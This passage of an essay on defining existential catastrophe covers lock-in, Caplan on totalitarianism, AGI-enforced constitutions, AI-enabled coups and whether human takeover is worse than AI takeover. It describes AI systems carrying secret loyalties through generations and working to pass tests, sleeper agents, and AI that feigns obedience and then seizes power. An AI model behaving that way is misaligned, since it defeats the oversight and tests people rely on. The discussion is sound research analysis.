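The formula depends on what it means to work out the expected value "if *C* happens". Greaves illustrates this with a case called *Secret lock-in*. A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms and reasonably hopes to win within a lifetime. In fact, powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows. Later, everyone finds out. Greaves's intuition is that the takeover was the existential catastrophe, and that people merely learn about it when they discover the truth.

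Suppose that before the discovery, people reasonably put the chance of lock-in at 10%. The future is worth 10 if the regime falls and 0 if it does not, so its expected value is 9. People usually account for new information by *conditioning*, which means discarding every possibility that does not fit the information and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. When people find strong evidence of lock-in, the regime is nearly always locked in, so the expected value falls to almost 0. The discovery itself therefore counts as an existential catastrophe under conditioning.

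*Counterfactual imaging* means working out, for each possibility, what would have happened if people had made the discovery there. Finding a secret document does not make a regime permanent, so a regime that could have fallen still could, and in that case the document is misleading. The chance of lock-in stays at 10%, the expected value stays at 9, and the discovery is not a catastrophe. Greaves prefers this result, though she thinks one could accept the other result, since it would not lead anyone to use resources badly.

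Imaging also helps with a problem in Carlsmith's footnote. If an existential catastrophe is any large drop in expected value, then learning that the universe is much smaller than people thought could be one. Under imaging, this discovery does not count as a catastrophe, because it does not change the size of the universe.

The takeover is still a difficult case because whether it counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how it is described. Suppose people would have given such a regime a 10% chance of lasting, and it does last. If the event is described as "a dictatorship takes over", it lowers the expected value only from 10 to 9. If it is described as "a permanent dictatorship takes over", which is also true, it lowers the expected value to 0 and counts as an existential catastrophe.

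Objective chances, which are how likely things really are regardless of what anyone knows, would avoid this. President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, and it is natural to read that as a claim about the crisis itself. In *Secret lock-in*, the objective chance of recovery collapses when the regime becomes permanent, and the later discovery doesn't change it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also had objective probabilities in mind. But chemistry, psychology and political science could each assign a different chance to the same event, and someone would have to say which one matters.

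Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities, the ones that a person's evidence supports, partly to avoid this complication. But if everybody knows that a permanent tyranny began in 2010, the expected value of the future already reflects it, and supposing that it happened does not lower that value. The tyranny can therefore be called an existential catastrophe only relative to the evidence people had before it began.

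### A disaster that ends

In *Short-lived astronomical suffering*, a powerful sadist creates a vast number of people in the 21st century, more than the expected number who will live after 2200. Their lives are nothing but torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal.

Suppose this suffering is worth −15. The expected value of the future then falls from 10 to −5, a loss one and a half times as large as the loss from extinction. On the plain expected-value definition, the episode is clearly an existential catastrophe. Greaves's preferred definition excludes it by requiring a *permanent* loss of expected value. From the standpoint of the 2020s, the loss could be called permanent, since nothing later makes up for it. But the condition can also mean that, from every later date, the remaining future is worth far less than it would have been, which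 is no longer true by 2200.

The table applies one definition from each family to Greaves's three cases. For potential, it uses the best future still possible.

| Case | Premature extinction | Actual value | Expected value | Best future still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret lock-in: the takeover | No | Yes | Yes, under the description "permanent takeover" | Yes, if escape is truly impossible |
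| Secret lock-in: the discovery | No | No | Yes with conditioning, no with imaging | No |
| Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch | No | About 99% likely | Yes | No |
| Short-lived astronomical suffering | No | Yes | Yes, unless the loss must be permanent | No, since it falls only from 100 to 85 |

Greaves excludes the sadist on practical grounds, because the case is unrealistic and the scenarios that worry people in practice all lower the value of the whole remaining future. That is a fair reason to narrow a definition, but it does not make the excluded case any less bad. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* explains that existential and suffering catastrophes overlap but are not the same. A person who mainly wants to prevent suffering may therefore need a separate term.

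### Choosing a baseline

These calculations mostly measure losses from today's expected value. Bostrom's account of flawed realization starts from the value that humanity could otherwise have achieved, which may be much higher. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 100 and today's expected value is 10. A civilisation that settles permanently at 10 falls 90 points short of the best feasible future but loses no expected value. An event that cuts the expected value from 10 to 0.5 loses 95% of it and counts as an existential catastrophe at either threshold, although the absolute loss is only 9.5 points, about a tenth of the settled civilisation's shortfall.

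Ord sometimes measures from the higher baseline. Convergence Analysis quotes him saying that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds the current state of civilisation, merely locking in the current state would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child does not suffer straight away, but may have lost most of what its life could have been.

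An expected value of 10 can also arise in very different ways. If there is a 10% chance of a future worth 100 and a 90% chance of one worth nothing, the most likely outcome is terrible by either standard. But perhaps almost every possible future is worth about 10, as might happen if the default future falls far short of the best one. Then hardly any event would reduce expected value by much, so there is little existential risk by that measure. Someone who measures losses from 100, with a threshold of 50%, would instead say that an existential catastrophe is nearly certain.

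Measuring from today's expected value has the odd effect that fewer outcomes count as catastrophes when the expected future is worse. If that value were only 1, a permanent dictatorship worth 2 would count as an improvement. Bostrom's higher baseline counts too many outcomes as catastrophes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that he compares the world with its most optimistic potential, so every failure to bring about a eucatastrophe counts as a catastrophe.

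Today's expected value of the future is the better baseline for judging what a particular event, such as a coup or an AI takeover, would change. It is a poor guide to whether the future will be good, because a future can match today's expectations and still be very disappointing.

Neither baseline specifies how large a loss has to be to count. Convergence Analysis would reserve the term for the loss of the vast majority of humanity's potential and put smaller lasting losses in a separate category. Some of those smaller losses would still matter a great deal. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0% but make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. If the future would otherwise be worth 10 on average, provided humanity survives, the expected value is 9.9 without the world government and 9.5 with it. Someone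 trying only to avoid existential catastrophe would choose the world government, even though it is the worse option, because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the same argument, therefore proposes a wider category of "grand challenges", where people's decisions could change expected value by at least 0.1%.

A commenter on the forum version of *Against Maxipok* doubts that the gap between the categories is so important. They suspect that most harmful lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would leave less than 10% of the value civilisation could otherwise have had, and so would count as existential catastrophes anyway. This may be right, but nobody has shown it. Bostrom has said that the concept of existential catastrophe is less useful if plausible futures range smoothly from bad to good than if they fall into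 two distinct groups. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* makes a related criticism, that terms like this one have entrenched some early rules of thumb and drawn people away from comparing expected values directly.

### Events, drift and inaction

An existential catastrophe can develop slowly, although catastrophes usually happen on a particular date. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes *decisive* risks, which involve abrupt and dire events, from *accumulative* ones, in which smaller, connected disruptions build up and gradually cross critical thresholds. Gradual disempowerment fits the accumulative type. Ord's definition can include such cases because he dates a slow catastrophe to the point of no return. For climate change, that point could come long before the worst effects.

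But there may be no obvious point of no return. Suppose every year brings an unexpected setback that removes 3% of the remaining expected value. No single year comes close to a 50% threshold, but after a century the expected value has fallen from 10 to about 0.5, a loss of 95%. Under one definition Greaves considers, which is based on comparing the objective chances at two different times, the whole century would be an existential catastrophe, but none of the years in it would be.

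That works only if the setbacks are unexpected. If everyone could see the decline coming, the expected value was already low at the start and does not fall further. Greaves notes that an almost certain bad outcome is close to being the status quo, so its arrival hardly changes the expected value. The more inevitable gradual disempowerment seems, the less it would count as an existential catastrophe by this measure. This is a serious weakness if the concept is meant to help people decide what to worry about.

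It is also unclear whether inaction can count as an existential catastrophe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity will settle other planets, and that the future is worth 19 if it does and 1 if it does not. The expected value is 10. Learning to live on other planets would add 9, and never doing so would lose 9, or 90% of the total. This loss is about as bad as an existential catastrophe, but it is odd to call a failure to do something an event. Greaves thinks it natural, though not compulsory, to say that founding the first self-sufficient settlement is an event but never founding one is not. Cotton-Barratt and Ord agree that events are easier to think about. If life never appears on a planet where it might have, they would rather say that the planet missed a eucatastrophe than that it underwent a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

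An event that makes settlement much less likely, such as a binding treaty against it, could still be an existential catastrophe on Greaves's account. This seems a reasonable compromise for inaction that has an identifiable cause, but it does not cover cases where people could do better at any time and never do.

An existential catastrophe can also go unrecognised by the people in it, who might even celebrate the change that made it permanent. Ord's examples of a "desired dystopia", which Convergence Analysis quotes, include worlds that never recognise some serious injustice and worlds in which people deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel.

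### How ethics enters the definition

Applying any of these definitions except extinction requires a view about what is valuable. Bostrom says his definitions of extinction and permanent stagnation are purely descriptive, but those of flawed realization and subsequent ruination require a value judgement. He imagines a reliable genie that offers to grant humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they could choose a dismally flawed future without realising it.

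People also disagree about how bad extinction would be. *Totalism*, the view that an outcome's goodness is the sum of the welfare in all the lives it contains, implies that extinction would be enormously bad if future lives would mostly be good. The implications of "person-affecting" views, which roughly judge outcomes by how they affect particular people, are less clear, since those who never exist are not there to miss anything. Someone who thinks preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness may also doubt that extinction would be bad. Others think humans harm animals so much that an early human extinction would be an improvement.

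People who reject totalism can still have reason to care about existential catastrophe. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who regards the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes the search for knowledge and for a more just society. On this view, an existential catastrophe would be bad because it would end the project or leave little room to continue it.

Greaves notes that people who are not troubled by extinction are still likely to want a word for things like a permanent totalitarian takeover. Her formula does not work for them because it uses the loss from extinction as the benchmark. Suppose that today's expected value is −5 and extinction is worth 0. The loss from extinction would then be −5, and with α at 50%, any event with a loss greater than −2.5 would count as an existential catastrophe. That would include an event that changes nothing, with a loss of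 0, and one that raises the expected value from −5 to −3, with a loss of −2. Greaves assumes that extinction would be enormously bad and says that anyone who disagrees will need another benchmark. Someone who disagrees because of the harm humans do to animals, for example, could use a benchmark that counts only the value of the human lives that extinction would prevent.

In Bostrom's scheme, every premature extinction is an existential catastrophe, even if it would be relatively benign under some theories of value. He adds that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition, since one might prevent a worse one. His scheme makes extinction easy to classify, but someone can accept that an event is an existential catastrophe and still ask whether it is worth preventing.

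A purely descriptive definition would use no evaluative terms. Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord both suggested to her that this might have advantages. It might make the subject easier to discuss in scientific settings that discourage explicit value judgements. With a descriptive definition, people who disagree about ethics can also agree on which events are existential catastrophes and argue about how bad they are, whereas with an evaluative one they agree that existential catastrophes are terrible and argue about which events qualify.

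Greaves is not convinced that either arrangement is better. Scientists could leave the general concept evaluative and study particular events, such as an AI-enabled lock-in, in more neutral terms. She also observes that the only existing purely descriptive definitions are based on extinction, and that these are too narrow. Still, she sees some use in adding descriptive conditions to an evaluative definition, such as requiring the loss to be permanent or to result from badly managed technology. Such conditions direct attention to the cases that seem most important but leave others out.

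*Democratising Risk* goes further and proposes separating the study of extinction and catastrophe from the ethics of human extinction. It argues that abstract and ambiguous definitions often hide moral and empirical assumptions, which can affect what risks researchers study and what policies they recommend. This criticism applies well to the word "potential", since two people can both fear for humanity's potential while hoping for very different futures. It applies less well to Greaves's formula, which has an explicit term for value, V, that somebody has to specify.

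*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* shows how to separate questions about probability from questions about values. The expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by the average loss if it happens. Researchers can study the probability without agreeing on ethics, but putting a figure on the loss requires explicit choices about values. Any losses that could occur without the event have to be added to the total.

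Carlsmith's first five premises similarly separate the questions. They describe an AI takeover in almost entirely factual terms, so people with very different values can discuss how likely it is.

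## Bad futures locked in under human control

People can also discuss, without first agreeing about ethics, how a bad future might become permanent while humans stay in charge. The case for worrying about this has four premises, and only the last is about value:

1. Advanced AI could make an institution or a set of values last for an extremely long time.
2. Some people would gain the power to use AI in this way.
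3. Some of them would use it.
4. The result would be very bad.

This argument works at least as well if AI systems do exactly what their owners want, whereas Carlsmith's depends on AI systems having objectives that their designers never intended.

### Why past tyrannies ended

In a 2005 post on the blog Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived by nature or by accident. Such regimes hardly threaten the long-term future if they are short-lived by nature, but if accidents ended them, a later regime might learn how to avoid those accidents. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Caplan argued that they were short-lived mostly by accident.

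Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and lost power only through military defeat. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and Caplan points out that their hold on power was very secure even while millions of their subjects starved. Change came with their successors. Nikita Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy, and Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms escalated until the Soviet Union fell apart. In Caplan's view, these systems ended because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain them, not because their countries could no longer bear the losses.

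He thinks the most important reason was comparison with other countries. Senior officials saw more of the outside world than most of their subjects, and could tell that people there were richer and happier. A regime can shut the world out, as North Korea does, but then it cannot borrow ideas and falls behind its neighbours, until they can remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world state would have neither problem. Its officials would have no other countries to compare it with, and it could stagnate without a rival overtaking it.

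*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, lists better surveillance in its summary of the technologies Caplan thought could stabilise a totalitarian regime. In his chapter, however, Caplan doubts that surveillance would make a regime last longer. He grants that it would help root out dissent, but thinks the real threat is a secret sceptic who rises to the top of the party. He worried more about brain scans that could expose such people, drugs or genetic selection that could make a population docile, and life extension that could remove a ruler's need for a successor.

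He also estimated the probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
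| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Together, the 5% and 25% figures imply that Caplan gave a single world state at most a 20% chance of forming. He called the exercise guesswork and wrote in a later Econlib post (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. The historical evidence is also thin, since he counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one data point. A regime that fell after a thousand years would be terrible, but it might leave nearly all of the long-term future intact.

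### How AI could remove the causes of change

Most of Caplan's rulers still needed human successors. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how a regime could do without them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. The philosopher William MacAskill summarises their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), using the example of a dominant world power that wants to enforce one constitution forever.

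The regime trains an AGI that understands the constitution and whose goal is to enforce it, then gives the AGI the means to do so. The AGI might run the country itself, or all military and police robots could follow the constitution, stop anyone from building robots that do not, and refer unclear cases to the AGI. The regime stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained network behaves, in several places so that no single attack can destroy them all. Later versions will keep learning and may drift from their goals, so the regime reloads the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

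Such copying could be very reliable. Suppose the regime keeps five copies, each with an independent 1% chance of damage in any year, and repairs them once a year to match the majority. The repair can fail only if a majority of the copies, at least three, are damaged in the same year, and the chance of that is about 1 in 100,000. With eleven copies, the chance that a majority are damaged is about 1 in 2 billion. No human institution is nearly this reliable, because officials cannot give their successors an exact copy of their convictions.

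These figures cover only random damage. If the original AGI misunderstood the constitution, every copy will preserve the mistake. The original will also face questions that its makers never imagined, such as cases about digital minds. It would have to learn a lot before it could decide them, and what it learned might change its views. This is a difficulty for a regime that wants to preserve one detailed set of rules, but less of a problem for the general claim about lock-in, because MacAskill's idea of lock-in includes values that come with rules for their own revision. A civilisation could keep changing for a million years and still stay within a narrow and bad range of possibilities.

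*AGI and Lock-in* defines lock-in by a drop in uncertainty. Before a certain time, many long-run outcomes are open, and afterwards only a much smaller set has a non-trivial probability. An outcome can therefore be locked in even though change is still possible, as when a dictator could free everyone tomorrow but almost certainly never will. MacAskill regards such cases as central.

MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that a dominant world power will arise in the decades after AGI, and such a power would have no foreign rivals. Several powers could also reach a lasting arrangement. Two countries might sign a treaty and build all their military and police AI to obey it, if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to trust them. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that no country could conquer another. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage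 because attackers eventually found new methods, but such an advantage might last once there was nothing important left to invent.

One objection to the possibility of lock-in is that civilisation has always been in flux, and hardly anyone has predictably shaped the distant future. Some people who care about the long-term future conclude that the effects of present actions will "wash out" over time, except for actions that prevent extinction. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. History has kept moving because rulers die, children reject their parents' values, subjects rebel, inventions upset the existing order and foreigners invade. Advanced AI might end all of these. The flux could therefore stop, but whether it will stop this century depends on how far AI accelerates technology. MacAskill assumes it is at least reasonably likely that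 AGI will arrive within the lifetimes of people alive today and cause explosive progress.

MacAskill has a further reply to people who worry about AI takeover but expect other events to have no predictable effect on the far future. AI systems that took over would probably build a large civilisation of their own, so anyone who calls their takeover bad for the long-term future is judging that this civilisation would be worse than one under human control. That judgement already accepts that an event this century can predictably affect how good the far future is, and not just whether it contains a civilisation. They would then need a special reason to think that it makes no difference which humans are in control. MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possibilities are spread, to fall by about a third this century, and he attributes most of that fall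 to events other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

### Taking power without helpers

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who might refuse to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI loyal to one person could remove this check by doing all of these people's work. A coup leader would deliberately end the dependence on human labour that Kulveit and colleagues describe societies gradually losing without intending to.

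The loyalty might be open. Suppose that an army facing a dangerous rival buys robots to replace its soldiers, and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which comes first if the two conflict, because there is little time and the head of state is the commander-in-chief. The robots will then sometimes carry out illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused. Davidson and colleagues also imagine a popular president who replaces civil servants with AI systems that put presidential directives first and make only minimal checks that an order is legal.

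An AI system's loyalty to one person could also be secret. The head of an AI company might replace most of the staff with obedient AI systems, then order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the same person. Each generation could pass the loyalty to the next, until an army bought systems that had it. The army's own tests might come too late, because the systems could have had the loyalty for several generations and worked hard on passing them. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI models that conceal a goal until they get a chance to act on it. But Davidson and colleagues say that the deception in current models is basic and easy to find, and that it would be very hard to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent system today without anyone noticing.

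A small group could seize power even without any AI in the army if nobody else had access to equally capable systems. It could use its AI to find weaknesses in a constitution, run propaganda, hack military computers or design weapons. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or billions of AI workers, if each used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. The group would not have to defeat an entire army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from stepping in.

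Caplan doubted Bostrom's suggestion that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might subjugate all the others. In a footnote to his chapter, he wrote that modern communications made it highly implausible that the first country could keep its monopoly long enough to do so.

Davidson and colleagues argue that AI may be different. Once AI systems can do AI research, progress may speed up so much that a lead of a few months becomes an enormous gap. Rising costs may also drive competitors out, and governments may merge the remaining projects for security. As evidence that the field was already concentrated, Davidson and colleagues note that by April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. But three companies trading the lead is also a sign of competition, which supports Caplan. The disagreement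 mostly depends on how much automated research would speed up progress, which can't be determined from a benchmark ranking.

A coup requires much less than world domination, though. A president could take over one country even if foreign companies had equally good AI, as long as the people at home who might resist didn't have it. If that country was the world leader in AI, the new ruler might then be able to extend control abroad.

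Davidson and colleagues believe that countermeasures could make the risk very low. They want AI developers to train systems to refuse to help with coups, check them for secret loyalties and share their best capabilities with several independent groups. They also want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. A leader trying to take power might remove some of these protections, but having to fight openly to do so would at least warn everyone else.

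It is hard to design military AI that refuses illegal orders, because it can be unclear which orders are illegal. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may give opposite orders and each claim to be acting legally. Present military AI systems leave such questions to their human operators. A robot that could stop a coup would sometimes have to reject an order its commander insisted was legal, and many people would be reluctant to trust a machine with that judgement.

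### Mistaken majorities and hasty bargains

A society can also lock in a bad future without anyone seizing power, for example if most people sincerely agree on a moral view that is wrong.

In the past, such mistakes did not last forever because each generation passed on its values imperfectly. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances mainly when older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works similarly. If it does, the ability to design minds could stop it. Most new minds will probably be AI systems whose preferences someone has chosen, and parents may one day be able to choose their biological children's preferences too. People who are certain they are right will see no harm in passing on their convictions intact. If slave owners in 1700 had been able to do this, most of them might well have passed on their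 belief in slavery.

People might also make their own beliefs permanent. Someone with enough control over their own mind could make their faith immune to all future evidence, or prove their loyalty to a party by making it irreversible. MacAskill suggests that everyone, not only fanatics, could face strong social pressure to permanently abhor whatever views their community finds unacceptable. Some of those views will deserve it, but nobody has ever known exactly which ones.

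This argument is more speculative than the one about coups. Planck was describing scientists, not measuring how moral views change, and adults do sometimes change their minds. A majority could also decide to leave its descendants free to disagree. But the conditions are easier to meet than for a coup, since no one has to break a law, hide anything or have bad intentions.

Making a binding commitment too early can also close off options. MacAskill's main example is the division of space. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever gets them first could keep them indefinitely. Under a "finders keepers" rule, the groups that are strongest when settlement begins would end up with nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. A carefully designed procedure might be better, but any mistake in its principles would last just as long.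 Owners might later trade or give away some of their star systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

This decision could come surprisingly early. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to galaxies beyond it. The craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival, so people could claim the stars without traveling to them. Nobody can do this now, because it would require collecting a large part of the sun's energy. A narrower version of the problem is closer. In a Forethought podcast, the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss how SpaceX's Starship rocket might give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether it could use that lead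 to lock its rivals out of space.

Dividing space among many owners would at least avoid putting it all under one ruler. The danger is that people will do this before they have thought about who should get a share, what the owners may do there, and whether later generations or digital minds have a claim.

### Would people use this power?

A ruler who could lock in the future might choose not to. Some would want to keep thinking about their values, and others might hand over power when their term ended, as many presidents have. MacAskill accepts that even a global dictatorship could leave a wide range of futures open if the dictator later reflected on their values or stepped down.

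But history is discouraging. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. MacAskill puts the number of Cathars killed at about 200,000. Mary I of England burned Protestants, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics. Stalin's purges between 1936 and 1938 killed around a million people. None of these rulers could make their victory permanent, but they would probably have done so given the means.

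Thorstad's objection to Carlsmith, that agents with several goals need not seek power no matter what they must give up for it, is therefore weaker here. Many humans have already sacrificed a great deal for power, so we don't need a theory of goals to infer that some will. A single such person who succeeded would be enough to lock in a bad future, even if most people and most leaders would not make those sacrifices.

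Good intentions may do little to prevent lock-in. Rulers can protect whatever they value more easily if they stay in power, and other people want power too. MacAskill notes that refusing to lock in one's values can look reckless, because a fascist regime might take over later. A fascist could use the same reasoning to justify locking in fascism against a later democracy. Life extension would add a selfish motive, since rulers who expected to live for thousands of years could enjoy the benefits of lock-in themselves.

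Rulers might also make their power permanent through steps that each seem temporary, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". For example, a world government could secure its power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. This works only if the risk of failure at each step is small. If every step has a 5% chance of failure, the government has a 60% chance of surviving the first ten steps, which take it past 10,000 years. After twenty steps and about 10 million years, the chance is 36%, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the government gets better at securing its power, so that the chance of failure halves with every step, its chance of lasting indefinitely is about 90%.

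The early steps toward lock-in might be popular. Rapid progress in AI could give small groups the means to make biological weapons, and widespread surveillance would be one way to stop them. A government could build the surveillance for that reason and realize only later that it could also help make its rule permanent. In what Greaves calls secret lock-in, the public doesn't learn that a regime has become permanent until long afterwards. In the surveillance example, even the rulers may not know at first.

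### Why obedient AI does not solve the problem

Much work on AI safety tries to make AI systems do what their users or designers intend. Success would make misaligned power-seeking less likely and so lower Carlsmith's estimate, but it would not stop someone from intending something terrible. *Here Are The Pathways* lists "successful alignment to bad values" among the mechanisms behind an AI-enabled totalitarian regime.

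More reliable alignment makes it safer for a would-be dictator to stage a coup with AI. The plotter has to trust the system, and one that only appeared loyal could take power for itself as soon as the coup had succeeded. Davidson and colleagues think this could well happen to someone who mistook a deceptive system for an obedient one.

Aligned AI would carry out a mistaken majority's wishes more faithfully. It would do the same for governments that asked it to negotiate a division of space within days. A well-aligned adviser might warn them that they were deciding too fast, which could help people who want to hear it. But MacAskill observes that rulers would also have advisers telling them that they could keep power for as long as they liked, and exactly how.

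Some kinds of alignment would do more to prevent a coup. An AI system that obeyed the law and refused to help anyone take power illegally would be an obstacle, much as a conscientious officer is. But it would need some willingness to resist the people in charge of it, which worries safety researchers. A rule against helping with coups is narrow, so designers may be able to combine it with obedience in nearly everything else. The rule still would not stop a mistaken majority from legally locking in a bad future.

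The risks of human and AI takeover are also partly linked. A commenter on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempted a coup with AI would probably give misaligned systems an easy chance to take over, because the plotter would have to trust them and could hardly rely on other people to keep them in check. Preventing human coups could therefore lower the chance of AI takeover. If the AI systems did take over from the plotter, the result would count under the six-premise argument, even though a human had started it.

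### Is human takeover worse than AI takeover?

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough Forethought research note, Davidson questions the common assumption that a human takeover would be better than an AI takeover, and leans towards the opposite view.

He starts by observing that people fall far short of their own moral standards, whereas the AI systems of early 2025 were mostly patient, honest and kind. He thinks the AI systems behaved better because of how they were trained. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans. Developers try to reward only good behaviour in AI systems, and can monitor them much more closely than society can monitor a person.

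However, the relevant comparison is between the humans and AI systems that would take over, not between the average human and the average AI system. A successful AI takeover would be evidence that the attempt to align the system had gone badly wrong. Davidson also thinks that the values of future AI systems are much more uncertain than those of humans. This can make the AI systems that take over worse than the humans who would, even if AI systems are better on average. Suppose that moral character is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for humans, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 for AI systems. If only those scoring below −1 would seize power, about 16% of each group would do so. Those humans would score about −1.5 on average, and those AI systems about −2.

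Davidson then argues that this picture is misleading because bad goals are not the main cause of a takeover. Someone with excellent goals might seize power to achieve them, and someone with poor ones might refrain out of respect for the law. An AI takeover would therefore be stronger evidence that developers had failed to make the system accept human control than that they had failed to give it decent values.

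Davidson expects the sort of person who would take over the world to be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless. MacAskill adds that likely dictators would be sadistic more often than other people. An AI system with strange goals might create a future with little value, but it would have no reason to take revenge on anybody. Davidson also expects an AI system that could take over to be too competent to make some of the disastrous errors a human might make, although a human who listened to AI advice could avoid them too.

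Davidson admits, however, that a dictator with no rivals and limitless wealth would have less need to do the terrible things dictators often do to stay in power. He also concedes that the kindness of existing models may not last. Developers increasingly train AI systems on automated tasks that reward results, which might produce drives to finish jobs and save resources rather than to care about anyone. If such a system took over, it might fill the future with things people would find worthless.

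In the forum discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one critic argues that an AI takeover is much more likely to cause human extinction, which almost no competent human wants. The critic points to goal misgeneralisation, in which a network learns a different goal from the one its trainers intended. A system meant to identify tumours might instead learn to identify the rulers that doctors place beside them in photographs, and a more capable system could learn a goal that makes no sense to humans. One reply was that such cases show AI systems failing to care about what humans tell them to, whereas Davidson had claimed only that they would care about things humans can understand. The critic accepted this and admitted to having no strong evidence that the goals of more complex systems would be harder to understand.

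Another participant thinks a human ruler might not spare everyone else. Past conquerors needed other people, and Hitler protected those around him partly for that reason. A dictator who could replace anyone with a more agreeable machine might let most of humanity die. The critic answers that nearly all human desires beyond physical needs involve other people, even the desire to see them cower, so a dictator would want some of them alive. Things might improve as long as people survive, but extinction would permanently rule that out.

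The value of that chance depends on the lock-in mechanisms. If a human regime might fall after a few centuries, the critic is right that survival is extremely valuable. If the ruler has made the regime permanent, the survivors may have almost no hope, and someone who cares most about preventing suffering might prefer extinction. The evidence about both AI and human character is weak. Davidson relies heavily on how chatbots behaved when they had nothing to gain, and no human has ever held the kind of power in question.

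As one commenter points out, people deciding whether to work on alignment should compare a world that barely solves the problem with one that barely fails to. Nearly aligned AI systems would be more likely to keep some human values than a typical misaligned system. This makes the gap between the two outcomes smaller than it first appears, though it doesn't show which is worse. It also suggests that an estimate limited to AI takeover leaves out outcomes of comparable importance.

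### When lock-in protects

Some lasting arrangements would prevent disasters. Two countries that could bind themselves never to attack each other would avoid war and the cost of preparing for it, and MacAskill thinks both might well want an AGI to enforce such a treaty. A permanent rule against dictatorship would also be a lock-in. Permanence alone does not make an arrangement bad, so the fourth premise has to depend on what people lock in and how they choose it.

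MacAskill gives two reasons, apart from bad character, to expect a dictator to choose badly. Moral progress often comes from having to justify one's views to people who disagree, and a dictator never has to meet anyone who does. People with different moral views can also often find a compromise that gives each of them most of what they care about, but a dictator has no need to look for one. These reasons do not apply to every lasting arrangement. A constitution that protected disagreement, for example, might preserve both moral progress and compromise.

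Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect the world against a totalitarian one better than the present system. Caplan was unconvinced. He expected any world government to start as a democracy, but saw at least a modest chance that it would later become totalitarian, with no free countries left to put pressure on it. He was particularly worried that exaggerated fears of global catastrophe would lead people to create one. He conceded that a small risk of totalitarianism would be worth accepting if humanity were doomed otherwise, so his advice depends on how large the other dangers are.

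A limited agreement may be safer than a complete one, but MacAskill warns that committing the world to only a few minimal moral norms might lead to a much more thorough lock-in. An expiry date would help because it makes people choose again. The US Constitution, which MacAskill mentions as a possible example of values that could last into the far future, originally barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment that would have lifted the restriction sooner. If those clauses had carried no date and an AGI had enforced them, Congress could not have passed its ban in 1807.

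## Suffering on a vast scale

The transatlantic slave trade took close to 12 million Africans into slavery. Most of the people who profited from it wanted cheap labour and cared too little about the suffering to stop. Similar indifference could cause far more harm if advanced technology allows people or AI systems to create enormous numbers of minds. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a million of them lived in torment, that would be 10^19 minds, more than 80 million times the number of humans who have ever lived.

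### How much suffering counts

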